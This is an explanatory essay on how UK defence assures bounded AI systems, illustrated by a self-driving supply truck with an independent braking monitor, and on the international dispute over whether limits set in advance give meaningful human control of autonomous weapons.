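Before software acts on live systems without human approval, somebody has to judge whether the evidence that it is safe is good enough. Engineers present that evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The argument is hard to make for AI because nobody can test every situation it might meet. Bounds reduce the number of situations the argument has to cover, and the Ministry of Defence requires them in JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI. Bounds matter most where nobody has time to step in, but the directive also applies to slower uses, such as language models in personnel work.

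### What the ministry requires

Paragraphs 74 to 78 of JSP 936 start from the premise that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its operational design domain or guarantee that it will be free of errors inside it. For example, a supply truck that has driven itself around a military base in dry weather for a year may still hit someone on a dry day.

The ministry therefore gives project teams several duties, all of them compulsory:

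- They must define the operating context and explain it to operators and to the people who own the risk.
- They must constrain the system's behaviour so that they can quantify the risks better.
- They must set performance targets and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.
- They must define and demonstrate an appropriate response to inputs that lie outside the design but that they can reasonably expect.

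The truck example shows how a constraint makes a risk easier to quantify. If the truck could drive on any road in Britain, engineers estimating how often it would injure someone would need to account for motorways, school runs and icy hills. If it stays inside the base and below 20 kilometres per hour, they mainly need to know how many people walk there, how often the truck meets them and how badly it would injure someone at low speed.

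If an operational system behaves outside its acceptable bounds, the ministry requires its users to take it out of service until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. This rule is sensible for a truck, which a soldier can replace, but harder to follow for a gun that is a ship's last defence.

These requirements need not conflict with the Ministry of Defence's objection to "early self-imposed limitations" in *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), the policy that JSP 936 puts into effect. The ministry thought such limitations risked being arbitrary, but its objection concerns the first stage of planning, before anyone knows what the system can do. It might apply to a decision at the outset never to automate trucks, but a speed limit that engineers derive from the truck's braking distance isn't arbitrary.

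### Who answers for the trade-off

In paragraph 93, the Ministry of Defence accepts that a project may have to trade ethical risks, including physical harm, against operational effectiveness. It requires a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to ensure that someone identifies and manages the risks of such a trade. Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations must appoint a RAISO. Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of the ministry's handbook for AI practitioners, that suppliers don't have to.

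Suppose a unit under attack wants its self-driving truck to carry ammunition at night, but engineers have tested it only in daylight. The engineers may not know how badly the unit needs the ammunition, and the commander may not know how poorly the truck's sensors work in the dark. JSP 936 implies that an identifiable officer should have addressed whether the truck could be used at night beforehand, when there was time to find out both. It contains no formula for weighing late deliveries against injuries.

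Members of the Ministry of Defence's ethics panel wanted the next version of the policy to give more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI (*AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025). If the truck stays parked at night, soldiers may have to drive the ammunition through the attack themselves.

Under JSP 936, a project's risk rating determines who must approve it. The budget-holding organisation can approve minor and moderate risks, major ones need oversight across defence, and the highest go to a top official or, exceptionally, to ministers. The rating is based on the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. A team that overestimates how well its safety monitor works will therefore rate the risk too low, and the project may go to someone too junior. This is a good reason to examine the evidence that the monitor works before assigning the rating.

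### The argument in five claims

The most readable British account of such evidence is Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the ministry's research laboratory, which calls it a "biscuit book" because people can dip into it over tea. Together with JSP 936, it supports an argument with five claims:

1. The team knows the domain in which the system will work.
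2. It has stated what the system must always or never do there.
3. Something enforces those limits.
4. The system's response at a limit is itself safe.
5. What the system can still do is worth having.

The truck's domain might be the roads of one base, in daylight and dry weather, with pedestrians and other vehicles about. Dstl advises testers to consider separately the inputs the software could accept, those it should expect in use, those that arrive when other equipment fails, and those an enemy creates. The truck's camera could have mud on its lens, or somebody could leave a cardboard soldier in the road. If the ministry buys a civilian truck, JSP 936 also requires the team to identify what military use adds to the domain. The manufacturer may never have tested the truck in smoke or with its satellite navigation jammed.

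Dstl finds it especially valuable for assurance to define what a system must always or never do. Requirements for AI are often vague, and developers express many of them only through examples in the training data. Engineers then can't trace a requirement to the part of the program that meets it, which they can do with ordinary software. A separate stopping rule makes this tracing possible for the behaviour it covers.

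The machine must also be able to obey the rule. A moving truck can't comply with "Never move with a person less than 8 metres ahead" if someone steps out 2 metres in front of it. It can comply with "Always brake fully when a person is less than 8 metres ahead", and a tester can use a recording to check whether it did. At 20 kilometres per hour, with half a second's delay and braking of 4 m/s², the truck needs 6.6 metres to stop.

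The team might add a laser scanner and a simple program that applies the brakes whatever the AI commands. This is a form of run-time assurance, which is used on experimental aircraft. Dstl points out that a team needs less confidence in the AI if the system has a trusted monitor of conventional design. It also advises teams to look for evidence against their own system, and suspects that those who find none haven't looked hard enough. The Ministry of Defence recommends test cases inside, on and beyond the boundary. For the truck, that means testing with people at 7, 8 and 9 metres, and with people who are crouching, carrying a ladder or half hidden by a parked car.

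The engineer John McDermid compares such a monitor to the mechanism that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), he says the evidence must show that the mechanism detects the boundary reliably and early enough to prevent harm.

Stopping is not always a safe response. Dstl notes that a stationary vehicle is fine in a parking space but dangerous on a level crossing or in the middle lane of a motorway. If the truck's route crosses the base's runway, the monitor can't just apply the brakes there, because the truck has to clear the runway first, possibly while it still has the fault that caused the problem.

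McDermid considers this the hardest kind of system to assure, because engineers must show that it can keep operating safely while something is wrong. A car may need only tens of seconds to reach the roadside, but an uncrewed ship might need days to reach port. The team could avoid the problem by choosing a route that doesn't cross the runway, even if it is longer.

Dstl remarks that a machine has little value if staying safe means that it hardly ever moves. Even moderate caution can considerably reduce the time a machine is available for use. If a truck stops needlessly after every hour of driving and someone takes 20 minutes to restart it, it will be out of action for a quarter of the time.

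An adversary can make this worse. Dstl warns that people could easily exploit a purely "benevolent" design, one that always gives way. If the truck waits whenever someone stands in front of it, one unarmed person can block a supply route. The team could let the truck reverse and take another road after a minute, or call a guard. Either is better than letting it push forward, but reversing is a new behaviour that needs its own limits and tests.

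### How much testing a monitor can save

Suppose the target is at most one harmful event per 100,000 hours. A team might base this on the record of human drivers, since JSP 936 allows a comparison with the performance of whatever the AI replaces. The number of harmful events also depends on how much the trucks are used. At that rate, one truck driving 2,000 hours a year would average one harmful event every 50 years, and 500 such trucks would average ten a year.

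With a monitor, and if its response always works,

*rate of harmful events = rate of unsafe commands × share of them that the monitor misses*

If the monitor misses 1 unsafe command in 10,000, the AI can issue one every 10 hours and the truck will still meet the target, because 1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000 per hour.

Testers can use the rule of three to show that a rate is low enough. If nothing goes wrong in *n* hours, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n* per hour. This is because, at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance that nothing goes wrong in *n* hours is *e^(−rn)*, which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3.

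| | Without a monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commands the AI may issue | 1 per 100,000 hours | 1 per 10 hours |
| Test hours without an unsafe command | 300,000 | 30 |
| Monitor trials without a miss | none | 30,000 |

One truck would have to drive day and night for 34 years to complete 300,000 hours. The monitor's 30,000 trials would take only 500 hours at one minute each, and engineers could run many of them on a test rig. For a simple enough monitor, a mathematical proof could replace some of the trials. The proof could show that the program always commands full braking when the scanner reports something within 8 metres, but not that the scanner detects a crouching person or that the brakes work.

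Most of the reduction in testing comes later, when developers change the AI. Dstl says that teams need to test again whenever the data, the algorithm or the hardware changes. Each new version would need another 300,000 hours of testing without a monitor, but only another 30 with one. The monitor's test results would remain valid as long as nobody altered the monitor, its scanner or the brakes, and the new AI didn't produce kinds of unsafe commands that the trials hadn't covered.

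The 30 hours are a minimum. An AI that averages one unsafe command every 10 hours has only a 5 per cent chance of passing such a test. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need to average about one every 285 hours. If the testers decide beforehand to tolerate one unsafe command, the test must last about 47 hours instead.

The combined claim depends on both results. Each has up to a 5 per cent chance of being misleading, so the chance that at least one is misleading could be nearly 10 per cent. To keep that chance to 5 per cent, the testers could aim for 97.5 per cent confidence in each result, which takes about 37 hours and 37,000 trials.

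The calculation also assumes that braking always works. If the brakes fail once in 10,000 activations, the truck has two equally likely ways to cause harm. The AI can then issue at most one unsafe command every 20 hours, and the test takes 60 hours.

All of this depends on the test conditions matching those in service. If the base has fog for 1 per cent of the year, a 30-hour test will include about 18 minutes of it on average and may well include none. A test this short can justify only a narrow domain, so the team can either test separately in fog or keep the truck parked when it is foggy.

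### When one fault defeats both the AI and the monitor

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor is as reliable when the AI goes wrong as it is in general. This assumption is false if a single fault can make both the AI and the monitor fail, which is called a common-cause failure.

If a better AI issued one unsafe command per 100 hours, a truck with a fully independent monitor would cause one harmful event per million hours, a tenth of the target rate. But if the AI and the monitor use the same scanner, and once every 10,000 hours it fails to show a person ahead, the AI will drive on and the monitor won't brake. The AI issues 100 unsafe commands in 10,000 hours, so the shared fault makes the monitor miss only 1 per cent of them. Even so, the truck would cause about one harmful event per 10,000 hours, ten times the target rate.

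| Unsafe commands during which a shared fault blinds the monitor | Hours per harmful event |
|---|---|
| none | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 91,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 |

Improving the monitor's program hardly changes the last two rows. Even if the program caught every unsafe command while the scanner worked, a scanner that was blind 1 per cent of the time would still lead to one harmful event per 10,000 hours. The 30,000 trials might not reveal the problem, especially if testers fed the program recorded data from a working scanner.

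Adding a second sensor to the monitor would let the truck meet the target again if the two sensors failed independently. If each is out of order 1 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are blind during 0.01 per cent of unsafe commands. But a dust cloud could blind both at once. Dstl tells teams to check redundant systems for common weaknesses, and gives shared training data as an example. If the monitor also used a learned program to recognise people, and neither program's training data included anyone in winter camouflage, using separate cameras would not help.

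Testing the complete truck can't easily show whether the AI and the monitor are independent. To be 95 per cent confident that a shared fault affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 unsafe commands, testers would need to observe 3,000 unsafe commands without such a fault. At one unsafe command per 100 hours, that takes 300,000 hours, the amount of testing the monitor was supposed to avoid. Most of the evidence for independence therefore has to come from the design. Engineers can list every part, power supply and data source that the two share, then deliberately make each one fail.

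They can also make the monitor brake when its scanner stops sending data or repeats the same picture. The monitor then risks braking unnecessarily rather than failing to brake when it should, which means somewhat fewer deliveries. This doesn't help when the scanner sends a normal-looking picture that omits a person who is there.

JSP 936 also requires teams to consider faults that spread between systems. Suppose ten trucks rely on one navigation signal, and each stops if the signal is lost. A signal failure will leave them all blocking the base's roads, perhaps in front of an ambulance, even though each truck has responded correctly by the standards of its own assurance case.

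### What other British guidance adds

JSP 936 requires a defined operating context but gives little guidance on how to define one. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2022), from researchers at the University of York, is more detailed. It sets out an eight-stage method for building a safety case. In the first stage, engineers define what the system can do by itself, then produce and validate a model of the domain and a set of operating scenarios.

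These descriptions affect one another. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, another York paper, discusses a self-driving shuttle that must handle junctions and pedestrian crossings, perhaps as heavy rain starts. The scope chosen for the domain may change which scenarios matter, so engineers may have to trade tasks against scope and justify the result. If the supply truck's team excludes rain, it no longer has to test wet braking, but it must specify what the truck does when rain starts halfway through a delivery.

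The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, takes a looser approach. Its working group on autonomous systems (SASWG) wrote *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) for use in any industry, without tying it to one development method, system lifecycle or form of safety argument. A team could follow SACE and use the objectives to check for omissions. Because the objectives are meant to apply so widely, they use words like "appropriate", and the team and its regulator have to agree on what counts.

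The truck's team cannot determine from this guidance whether one injury per 100,000 hours is acceptable, or whether 95 per cent confidence is enough. The Ministry of Defence deliberately provides no scale of dependability, and Dstl says the question of how much assurance is enough is unanswered. A universal number would probably be wrong for most systems, but without one, two competent teams could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

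The evidence itself also has gaps. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine why arguments for autonomous AI remain less certain than those for conventional safety-critical systems. They propose extending the usual methods within one framework, but expect this to go only "some way" towards closing the gaps. Engineers can assure a conventional monitor by older methods, which avoids part of the problem. This doesn't work for a task such as telling a soldier from a civilian, because any monitor that could check the answer would itself need a form of AI.

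### Does a bound just move the difficulty?

Bounds require engineers to describe where the AI will work, and critics can reasonably object that getting this description right may be as hard as showing that the AI behaves well everywhere. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that designers may have only an incomplete specification of the operating environment, or not know the environment at all. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, call the validation of operational design domains an open research question. They add that a system may struggle to detect that it has reached the edge of its domain.

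Car makers face the same problem. Their safety standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, known as SOTIF, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are safe. The troublesome ones are the unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of. A newer specification, PAS 8800, requires developers to generate artificial edge cases, which should reveal some of these scenarios. But *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a research workshop, calls the gap between models, simulations and physical systems a major obstacle.

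The objection is more serious for some kinds of bound than for others. A truck can measure its position, its speed and the time of day with simple instruments, so engineers can enforce limits on these without describing everything on the base. A limit such as "only in good visibility" is much harder to enforce, because the truck has to judge visibility with the same sensors that fog impairs. "Only where there are no civilians" is harder still. For bounds like these last two, the critics are largely right that the difficulty has moved to recognising whether the truck is within its domain.

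A simple bound, such as a fence around the route, limits where the truck goes but not what else is there. Dstl tells teams to consider unexpected things that may reasonably be present, such as livestock, and expected things that are missing, such as lane markings. The stopping rule covers a cow if the scanner reacts to any large object, which is an argument for rules that don't depend on identifying what is ahead.

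Larwood and colleagues suggest a safety margin around the expected operating conditions. If engineers have tested the truck in visibility down to 50 metres, they could park it when visibility falls to 100, so that a moderately wrong estimate does no harm. The unit would lose the use of the truck on some days when it could have driven safely. A team can also begin with a small domain and extend it as evidence accumulates. This is slower, but nobody has to foresee everything in advance.

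Removing the bound would not solve the problem either, because an unrestricted truck would still meet the same fog and cattle. The team would also lose the written description of the truck's intended operating conditions, in which they can notice omissions and others can find errors.

Bounds may also speed up development. Members of the Ministry of Defence's ethics panel argued in December 2025 that clear boundaries allow "confident decision-making and faster progress", according to the ministry's minutes. They offered no measurements, but the rapid software changes during the X-62A tests support their argument.

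### From directive to practice

In 2024 the Ministry of Defence said JSP 936 was in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that could not comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, exists but is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. Outsiders therefore can't see how the ministry wants teams to judge a particular bound.

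The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook. Whittaker says it sets out the evidence needed at each stage of a project and how to escalate problems. It also provides templates for cards describing individual AI models and for "system cards", which record a whole system's risks and environment. System cards matter for bounds because a description of the truck's AI model alone would leave out its monitor, scanner and brakes.

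In a 2026 study, Cockburn and Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in putting the directive's requirements into practice, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They consider the directive a sound foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

Contracts are another weak point. A minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025) confirms that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards as the ministry's own. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that contracts do not yet include concrete terms for the continued monitoring the directive demands. It warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use as conditions change. For example, if new buildings bring more pedestrians onto the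 truck's route, the AI may issue unsafe commands more often than it did in its 30-hour test, and the team will find out only if someone keeps counting those commands.

The rules may change. Until March 2026, the Ministry of Defence was asking companies which legal or practical barriers hindered testing and deployment, as part of its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence*. JSP 936 was also due for review by November 2026, two years after the current version appeared.

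## The dispute over whether limits set in advance count as human control

Even when engineers can show that a weapon stays within its limits, governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the people who set those limits control what it does. They debate this in terms of meaningful human control, a contested standard for how far people must direct a weapon and answer for its actions. The dispute is hardest to settle when nobody has time to approve a shot. If only approval at the moment of firing counts as control, nobody controls a ship's gun in automatic mode, and a rule strictly requiring human control would ban it.

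### The British and American rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time, or control it by setting its operational parameters beforehand. The ministry thinks always insisting on live supervision could needlessly constrain performance. Its example is a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship's defences may have to detect the threat and open fire faster than a person could react.

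The rest of the policy is more cautious. The ministry doesn't assume that more autonomy makes a weapon more capable, and its default is to have people and machines work as a team. It opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful human involvement throughout their lifecycle, and says Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any.

The policy contains no test for whether parameters are tight enough. A sailor who sets a gun to fire only at fast objects within 2 kilometres of the ship has set parameters, and so has an officer who tells a drone to attack any armoured vehicle in a province for a month. The ministry would judge each case separately and review the legality of each new weapon. The ethics panel that helped with the ministry's AI principles had no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

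The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete an attack within a time and area consistent with their intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request input from an operator before continuing.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review if they meet all of these conditions:

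- an operator supervises the weapon and can override it;
- its targets are materiel, meaning equipment, and not people;
- it provides local defence for a base, vehicle or vessel with people there;
- it is meant to intercept time-critical attacks, or saturation attacks that would overwhelm a crew.

A Phalanx gun on a destroyer fits this description. The exemption removes only the senior review. The requirements for testing, training and human judgment still apply, and officials must document why a weapon qualifies. An operator can hardly supervise a gun that has five seconds to hit a missile, so the Americans depend on limits set in advance, much as the British do. The policies differ mainly in that the British one openly counts those limits as a form of control.

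President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days and requires a review every year afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One of its aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgment. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no revised text appeared to be public by early December. Congress may also add rules, as a Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

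The revision could also change definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the narrower terms. The definition matters in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government had refused any restrictions. Under the directive's definition, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles is an autonomous weapon. A promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons would therefore rule out some missile defence if it used that definition, but might not if it covered only weapons without any human supervision.

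### The Red Cross limits and the UN talks

The ICRC wants binding international rules. Its 2021 position would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For the rest it proposes limits of several kinds:

- on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- on the duration, area and scale of use;
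- on the situation, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

It would also require effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

The situation may change after any decision made in advance, and the limits on duration and area address this weakness. Suppose a civilian aircraft strays into a defended area once every 50 hours on average. A weapon left in automatic mode for two hours has about a 4 per cent chance of encountering one. Over three days, the chance rises to about 76 per cent. The person who switched the weapon on may have made the same judgment in both cases, but that judgment is much less likely to remain valid for three days than for two hours.

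A ship's gun in open water could meet most of these limits. Its targets are missiles, its range is short, and the captain can leave it off until an attack is likely. The requirement for timely intervention is harder to meet. The gun probably passes if being able to switch it off between engagements is enough, but it fails if a person must be able to stop each shot.

Governments discuss such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed treaty negotiations that would produce a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that a group of seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier.

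The conference agreed to less than either proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposing a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

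Consensus lets a minority of states hold back many others, as a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots shows. The group published the count as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes these states as supporting negotiations or being open to them. A binding instrument would still have to settle whether setting a weapon's limits in advance counts as control. If it used a phrase such as "meaningful human control" without defining it, Britain could keep its present policy and say that it complied.

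### Authorising a machine's actions beforehand

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander sign an advance control directive authorising a system's future actions, which would make the decision deliberate and traceable. Devitt takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide.

The argument is that soldiers can learn to make familiar decisions faster, but nobody can greatly speed up careful reasoning about unfamiliar ones. Devitt would therefore move this reasoning to a simulator. The simulator would slow events down for a fast weapon, so that the commander could examine each choice, and speed them up for a submarine drone that does almost nothing for weeks, so that the commander didn't lose concentration. Lawyers, engineers and experienced operators would help the commander work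 through many versions of the mission and adjust the limits.

Devitt lists nine kinds of content for the document. The table applies them to a made-up case in which an uncrewed boat armed with a gun protects an anchored supply ship.

| Content of the directive | Possible entry for the boat |
|---|---|
| Description of the system | Speed, range, sensors and known weaknesses |
| Operating conditions | Waves below 2 metres and no fishing boats within 5 km |
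| Authorised missions and limits | Until 6 a.m., fire only at objects flying faster than 150 m/s towards the supply ship |
| Legal and other obligations | Rules of engagement and the legal review of the weapon |
| Commander's goals, values and attitude to risk | Lose the boat rather than fire towards the town |
| Lines of responsibility | The maker answers for the tracking software, the commander for the limits |
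| Safety procedures | How the supply ship's crew can stop the gun |
| Damage and retrieval | Who recovers the boat and unloads its gun |
| Records | All radar tracks, including those at which the gun did not fire |

The fifth entry is the most unusual because it records which risks the commander meant to accept. An investigator needs to know this as well as the target criteria, which specify what the gun will do. If a missile gets through because the boat's only possible shot was towards the town, this entry shows that the commander had chosen that result.

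Devitt also thinks a signature should count only if the commander was free to refuse and properly informed. A commander who signed after seeing only favourable test results would not be fully morally responsible, much as a misled patient has not really consented. The proposal therefore requires more than signing a form before each mission, because somebody has to check what the commander was told.

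Devitt acknowledges a "wealth of evidence" that advance care directives, the medical precedent for limits set in advance, fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways that nobody discussed. The reply is that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, which is impossible with an illness. This is persuasive for a gun that shoots at fast objects for one night, but less so for a drone that searches a city.

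The analogy has another weakness. A patient accepts risks mainly to their own body, but a commander accepts them on behalf of aircrew and civilians who have not consented. Consent therefore can't justify what the weapon does. The directive can show who authorised the weapon's action and why, and whether the commander had good reasons. Devitt claims no more than this, and proposes the directives only for weapons whose use is justifiable on other grounds. Australia, which Devitt uses as a case study, has not adopted them.

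### Bounds as a means of control

Schraagen goes further and argues that bounds make meaningful human control possible. A weapon that set its own goals would be unpredictable, and no responsible commander would accept it. Existing weapons act only within limits that people set, so people control them through those limits.

On this view, approving each shot can be a poor form of control. Schraagen cites the engineer Cummings, who thinks mistakes are more likely when operators make life-and-death decisions under extreme time pressure than when planners choose a fixed target in advance. So a cruise missile sent to a chosen building may be under better control than a weapon whose tired operator has seconds to approve each target. For moving targets that appear without warning, Cummings would require certification, based on tests showing that the weapon does better than people in similar circumstances.

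Schraagen also cites the legal scholar Crootof, who warns that a very strict standard could lead to more deaths. If human control required an operator to know everything about the target area and be able to abort every attack, it would rule out some precision weapons and automatic ship defences. Armed forces might then use less accurate weapons and kill more civilians.

Eggert, who contributed to the same book as Schraagen, objects that controlling a system before activation doesn't show that people need no control afterwards. Schraagen accepts this and notes that people can still intervene with most defensive systems. Eggert also argues that someone may program a weapon to attack enemy fighters, yet be unable to explain later why it chose one person over another. Schraagen replies that the developers can't have tested such a weapon properly, so commanders shouldn't trust it.

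That reply works for a weapon that behaves unexpectedly, but not for one that follows bad rules exactly, as Patriot did when it shot down the British Tornado. Schraagen adds that guns like Phalanx pose minimal risk of wrongful harm because they fire at objects. But the aircraft that Patriot missiles hit that year were also objects, and three aircrew died in them.

One way to judge how much control a bound provides is by the share of targets meeting its criteria that a well-informed commander would have approved individually. For Patriot in Iraq, that share was probably 9 of 11 engagements. It might be much higher for a gun in empty ocean and much lower for a drone sent after any armoured vehicle in a province, because the drone could find ambulances and surrendering crews. Schraagen is right that preset limits can amount to control, but they provide less of it as the criteria include more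 targets that nobody would have chosen.

### A minimum of five seconds

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that Congress should guarantee people some time to think by requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack itself. In its hypothetical example, an intelligence officer's screen identifies a fast boat as hostile with 94 per cent confidence. The officer has time to read the number, but not to ask whether the radio signal it was based on came from that boat.

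The figure of five seconds comes mainly from studies of drivers who take back control from self-driving cars. With less than about three seconds, they can't build even a minimal understanding of the situation. Their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds, and more slowly after that. For an upper limit, ARI cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made it much harder to tell friend from foe.

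This is reasonable evidence that two seconds is too short, but weak evidence that five is enough. A driver can look at the road, whereas the officer sees only what the computer displays. The ten-second figure concerns old data, not the time a person needs to think. ARI calls five seconds a minimum and would let commanders require more.

ARI also cites the Tornado shootdown and says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. If the British account of about a minute is correct, the crew had about 12 times ARI's minimum and still made the wrong decision. Extra time is little use to a crew that, as Hawley pointed out, sees the situation only through the computer.

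The delay matters little against slow targets. A boat travelling at 25 metres per second covers 125 metres in five seconds, but a missile can cross the whole effective range of a Phalanx in that time. ARI therefore excludes systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as those that protect tanks from rockets, because the munition's speed and distance determine how long they have to respond. It would also let commanders waive the rule when operations require it.

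The exclusion creates a problem that ARI doesn't discuss. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so the exclusion would probably have applied to the accident that ARI uses as evidence. A rule that depends on the type of target protects a friendly aircraft only if the computer identifies it correctly. The rule would also be weaker when several recommendations arrive at once. If 20 arrive together and the same five seconds count for all of them, one operator has a quarter of a second for each.

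### The proposals applied to two weapons

The sides disagree less about last-ditch defence than their general argument suggests. The table compares how they would probably treat an automatic ship's gun and a drone that searches for missile launchers on land.

| Position | Gun against an incoming missile | Drone that searches for launchers |
|---|---|---|
| British policy | Acceptable with suitable preset limits | Possible, if human involvement suits the context |
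| US directive | Exempt from senior review if an operator supervises it | Needs senior approval twice |
| ICRC | Probably acceptable if a person can switch it off in time | Only against military objects, for a short time and away from civilians |
| Devitt | A commander signs for it in advance | The same, if its use is justified at all |
| Schraagen | Tested limits provide control | The same, but with more situations to test |
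| ARI | No minimum delay | Five-second delay unless a commander waives it |

None of them clearly rules out the gun. They differ more on the drone, because it has a wider choice of targets and there is usually time to ask a person.

### Can a commander foresee enough?

Critics of advance decisions can point to a long military tradition of distrusting detailed plans. Devitt cites the Prussian field marshal Moltke, who held that no plan reliably survives the first encounter with the enemy's main force. In the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British troops at Goose Green. Those troops could abandon the plan, but a machine will keep following its limits after they stop making sense.

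The best reply is to set narrower limits. A gun authorised to fire for two hours at fast objects approaching one ship will encounter far fewer unexpected situations than a drone authorised to search a province for a month. The American directive also requires a weapon to stop or request operator input if it can't keep to the intended time and area. This covers changes a machine can measure, such as the passing of time, but not changes such as the arrival of refugees.

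The accidents with Patriot and Phalanx also suggest that failures of foresight often involve ordinary objects. The weapons fired at returning aircraft, a cloud of chaff and an aircraft towing a target. Planners knew that all of these would be present and could have tested the weapons' criteria against them, though this is easier to see afterwards. To guard against such failures, commanders can list everything friendly or civilian that will be in the area and check whether any of it meets the criteria before they authorise automatic fire.

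### Who answers for a mistake?

Hundreds of people may help choose targets, write software and test a weapon. If the weapon kills the wrong person, each of them can say someone else made the decisive choice. Schraagen thinks shared work doesn't make accountability less clear, and that investigators should focus more on the organisation than on the last operator. But an organisation can accept a finding without anyone in it bearing the consequences. After the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, for example, the military disciplined nobody.

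The British policy prohibits deployment without clear lines of responsibility. The person who accepts responsibility must be satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. Devitt's document would separate what the manufacturer designed from what the commander authorised, so that each is accountable for a definite part.

A named person may also become a scapegoat. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they could barely influence. A captain who signs off on a gun's criteria can't personally check its software, so the signature should cover only what the captain could know and change. If the captain asks whether anyone has tested the gun near friendly helicopters and an engineer wrongly says yes, the captain's decision was reasonable and the engineer should answer for the false assurance. Holding the engineer responsible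 would require a record of the question and the reply, because the captain would be blamed if there were only a signature.

### When "time-critical" spreads to attack

An exception for urgent defence gives officials a reason to describe more weapons as urgent and defensive, and the American directive's wording leaves some room for this. Its exemption depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, and covers networked defences away from the base they protect. A separate exemption, for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, doesn't require the attack to be time-critical. A navy could send an uncrewed boat close to an enemy coast and still call the gun that protects it defensive.

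The pressure to move faster also extends to attack. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, cites Bloomberg's account of internal documents to report that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger role in designating targets. Choosing targets faster has many uses besides self-defence.

Supporters of the exception can reply that the directive limits it to local defence, operator supervision and materiel targets, so a weapon that searches for launchers wouldn't qualify. The directive also requires a new senior review if the military substantially changes the missions or targets of a weapon that has already passed one. These safeguards are real, but the requirements for local defence and operator supervision are easier to interpret loosely than the restriction to materiel targets. In a networked system, "local"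 can cover a large area, and an operator can count as supervising while watching a screen they don't understand.

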